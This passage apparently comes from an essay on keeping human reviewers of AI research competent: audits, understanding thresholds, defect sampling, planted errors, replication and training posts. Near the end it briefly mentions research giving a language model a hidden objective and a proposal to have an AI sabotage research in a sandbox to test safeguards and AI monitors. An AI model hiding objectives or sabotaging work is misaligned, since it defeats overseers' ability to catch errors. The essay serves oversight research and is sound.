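Auditors could also fail a team by mistake. If they wrongly failed 5 per cent of well-understood contributions, ten audits at a company with no problem would produce at least one failure 40 per cent of the time. A single failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but weak evidence of how common the problem is. Finding a rare problem by chance takes many more audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of audits would end in failure, auditors need 45 for a 90 per cent chance of seeing one. For rarer problems, auditors would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

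Nobody had piloted the audits when the proposal was published. The proposal is to start with about 22 audits at a leading AI company over three months, with no power to pause work. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90 per cent of the time. If they found very few gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at finding gaps. Auditing a few people on work they had no part in would help to show which, since a good audit should fail them.

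Regulators already examine nuclear operators and pilots individually. Bodkin and colleagues cite both as precedents but note that the science behind AI systems is much less settled. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots who had once passed training in navigating by radio beacons, and many still lost track of the flight. Passing an examination is good evidence of a skill only for a limited time, so a company would have to audit the same people repeatedly.

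### How much understanding is enough

Auditors also need a minimum standard to meet. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding a person needs to oversee AI on a particular task. The person must be able to test an answer instead of accepting it because it sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call in someone else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another.

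People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A software engineer should know which conditions must always hold in a program, but need not remember a language's exact syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest testing engineers unaided, for example by having them explain those conditions, diagnose a deliberately inserted bug and trace the cause of a past failure. A human computer at Muroc who knew that a shock wave leaves the sum of two pressures unchanged had this kind of knowledge.

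They don't say what score would be high enough. They think oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but offer no measurements to support this. Whether the collapse is sudden matters to anyone setting a pass mark, as these made-up figures show.

| Score on an unaided test | Serious errors found, if ability collapses suddenly | Serious errors found, if it declines gradually |
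|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 45% |
| 60 | 75% | 60% |
| 70 | 80% | 75% |

The natural pass mark is 60 in the middle column, but the last column has none, so the company has to decide how many missed errors it will accept. Researchers could find out which column is closer to the truth by giving many evaluators both the test and some work that contains known errors.

Lin and colleagues respond to the criticism that their idea is vague by saying they kept it general so that each field could fill in the details. That is a fair answer for code, where researchers can create known errors, but less satisfactory for judging whether a model is safe, where they often can't.

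None of the people who decide whether to release a system can master all the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each decision-maker write down what they understand themselves, where they rely on someone else and why that is justified. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, find someone they have good reason to trust, or decline to decide. John Glenn did something like this when he relied on Katherine Johnson's check of his orbit.

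To show their understanding, decision-makers would have to explain the safety argument, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence were weaker, and defend it without AI help. They might also have to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but had not yet taken them, so nobody knows whether the tests separate people who understand a decision from people who are good at talking about it.

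### Looking back at missed defects

A company can also measure how well its reviews work without testing what reviewers know. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling what AI produces, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and records of training runs. For each item, the company would note whether a person reviewed it, how closely, and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review, after it, or only once the work was in use.

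The results could be misleading, because reviewers would naturally spend longer on risky changes. If 5 per cent of the changes they read closely later proved defective, compared with 4 per cent of those they skimmed, the close reading probably did no harm. A company could get a fairer comparison by choosing at random which low-risk changes reviewers read closely.

The number of defects found also depends on how hard people look for them, as it did with Maskelyne's yearly list of corrections. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, which would make the AI's work look better than it is. Engineers can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but scientists often disagree about whether an analysis is flawed and may find out only years later.

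Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai did part of this, but only for bugs that its engineers had missed. The full measure would also cover the defects that people catch. Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than any of their other suggestions for tracking oversight. They also think companies may not want to publish results that reveal poor review, so they suggest sharing some measures only with auditors or governments.

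Two of their other measures concern evaluators. Software could record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output, although this raises privacy concerns and can't show how hard they are thinking. Companies could also compare AI working alone with AI working under human review. If the reviewed work is no better, the reviewers aren't improving it, even if they score well on a test of understanding.

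### Conditions for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues focus on how reviewers work. They recommend, among other things, that reviewers:

- record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation;
- get related actions to check together, instead of a constant stream of requests for approval;
- take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks;
- have no personal stake in approving the work.

Asking reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's answer serves the same purpose as Maskelyne's rule of pairing computers who lived far apart, which was meant to stop them from copying each other. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may add as little as a computer who copied.

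They also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A reviewer might spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or might gradually stop disagreeing with the AI. But fewer disagreements could also mean that the AI has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. If managers count minutes spent on a review, for example, a reviewer can leave the file open.

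Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that reviewers will adapt to AI agents without special help, as they learned when to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The point about speed is stronger, since Langley's human computers had about twenty years to adjust. There is also early evidence that people like systems less when the systems make them think harder, so reviewers may not adopt these measures unless employers require it.

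### Regular work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to regularly do their underlying work without AI. In AI research, this could mean writing and debugging a small experiment alone every week or two. ENIAC's programmers similarly worked through parts of a program on desk calculators, but they did it to test the machine, and any practice was a by-product.

A researcher who works without AI one day in ten, for practice, loses at most 10 per cent of their output, however good AI becomes. If AI makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, in ten days they do the equivalent of 9 × 4 + 1 = 37 days of unaided work instead of 40, a loss of 7.5 per cent.

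It is less clear that the practice would work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but report no trial of their own, and the experiments on pilots and doctors did not test whether practice restores a lost skill. The choice of exercise probably matters. Blanch's adding clerks practised all day without learning to judge a table, while Wilkinson learned a great deal from twelve equations because he solved the whole problem and checked the answer. An evaluator would probably learn more from finding out why one experiment went wrong than from writing a lot of routine code.

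### Planted errors

A more direct way to test reviewers is to put known errors into the work they check. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training. Planted errors might also help reviewers stay alert, because people are bad at watching for rare events and planting errors makes them more common.

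Planting errors lets a manager estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in some AI-written code, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 35 real ones. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, the 35 are about 70 per cent of the real errors, so there were about 50 in total and the reviewer missed about 15. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. The reviewer's true success rate could be from about 50 to 85 per cent, so the number of missed errors could be from about 6 to 35.

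If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate will be too optimistic. This is likely in AI research, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about simulating faults for plant operators. Planting real errors that reviewers missed in the past would partly solve this, which is another reason to keep the records that Chan and colleagues propose. The company also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the code.

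AI researchers have tried a version of this on models. Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Marks and colleagues in which some teams gave a language model a hidden objective and other teams tried to detect it. Chan and colleagues want companies to go further by instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a safe copy of their own systems, then measuring how often their safeguards detect the sabotage. That would test all the safeguards together, including any AI monitors, so a high score would not show that the human reviewers were competent.

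### Independent repetition

Maskelyne had two people calculate every month of the almanac. An AI company could not afford to repeat everything, but it could repeat the results that matter most for safety, plus a few at random. How much this reveals depends on what the second team receives:

| The second team gets | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original code and data | Results that nobody can reproduce | Bugs in the code |
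| A written description of the method | Bugs, and steps missing from the description | A bad method |
| Only the research question | A bad method, if the team chooses a different one | Assumptions that both teams share |

The second team should use a different company's AI models as well as different people, to avoid the blind spots that Chen and colleagues' agents and monitor may have shared. Even models from different companies may share errors if developers trained them on similar data or in similar ways, so using a different method probably helps more than using a different model. Checking its multiplications against the series helped the Tables Project more than multiplying twice would have.

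AI is making it easier to repeat research. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a tool that replicates a research paper from a single prompt. If AI does the repeating and people read only the verdict, the results may become more reliable without the people learning anything. To keep evaluators competent, a company would have to let them do some of the repeating, or at least have them trace the cause whenever two results differ, as Maskelyne's comparers did.

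AI research already has partial examples of independent repetition. Chen and colleagues tested their agents' best methods on a hidden benchmark and on larger models, but they were checking results from their own study. METR recalculated Anthropic's speed-up from one of the company's own indicators, so it still depended on Anthropic's data.

### Posts for newcomers

Most of these measures are for people who already have the skill. Newcomers need a way to acquire it, and AI now does much of the work that used to teach them. A training post would give a new researcher small but complete projects, with little or no AI at first and an experienced colleague to question the results. Lin and colleagues make the related suggestion that AI tools should support novices and experts differently and adjust as people improve.

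Computing offices trained people in this way without calling it training. Edwin Dunkin began by filling in forms about Mercury, and some of the Tables Project's computers learned mathematics at its lunchtime seminars. After beginners' work disappeared, the telephone companies relied on women who had learned before dial switching, a supply that would eventually run out. For AI research, the evidence is limited to short experiments such as Shen and Tamkin's.

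Paying for this training would be difficult. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, and a novice would cost far more and often do worse work. A company may also lose the people it trains to a rival, much as the British civil service trained men to program and lost most of them within a year. Governments or universities could fund some of the posts, since every company would benefit from a larger supply of evaluators. Newcomers would still need access to research at the leading companies, because a student who practises only on small public models may not learn to judge the systems that matter most.

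### Costs, pressure and authority

These measures all slow research down, but by very different amounts. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and only 150 hours of the company's, or about four weeks' work for one person. The estimate excludes the time needed to set up access and, more importantly, the time researchers would need to understand their work well enough to pass. Engineers now merge so much AI-written code that they might have to accept less of it to pass reliably, which could slow a company down much more than the audits themselves.

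Competition makes this hard for one company to accept. If a company pauses after a failed audit, a less careful rival may release first, and the company could respond by making its audits easier. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a legal requirement that applies to every leading company, with auditors the companies don't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand. A legal requirement would be premature until a pilot has shown that different auditors give the same grades.

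The people being examined have a reason to prepare answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, as in the invented case where the team leader's good explanation failed once someone asked to see the code. Auditors would also look for records from the time of the decision, though AI can write convincing records too. Bodkin and colleagues want to forbid punishing individuals, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. But a team whose failure would delay a major release would still be under pressure to pass.

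Lin and colleagues warn that such safeguards can become a ritual. If a company rewards speed, people will type the shortest answer that satisfies a prompt. They recommend using these checks only where the stakes are high or the situation is new, and giving people credit for the time they spend on verification.

Even a competent evaluator may have no power to stop the work. At the British government's tabulating centre in 1959, the woman who best understood the programs was due to become an assistant to the man she was training. In a comprehension audit, the auditors give the grade, but the company's research and engineering leaders enforce the pause, and the auditors can only check that they do. Lin and colleagues argue that people should be responsible only for what they can verify and change. If a job makes that impossible, the company should redesign the work, narrow the person's role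 or give the responsibility to someone who can act, because otherwise the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame.

The safety officer for Mariner 1 did have that power, and used it within five minutes of launch. The rocket was visibly erratic, so the officer could act without knowing about the missing bar in the equations. Evaluators of AI research will seldom get such a clear sign, so a company would have to decide in advance who can pause a project over a doubt, and for how long.
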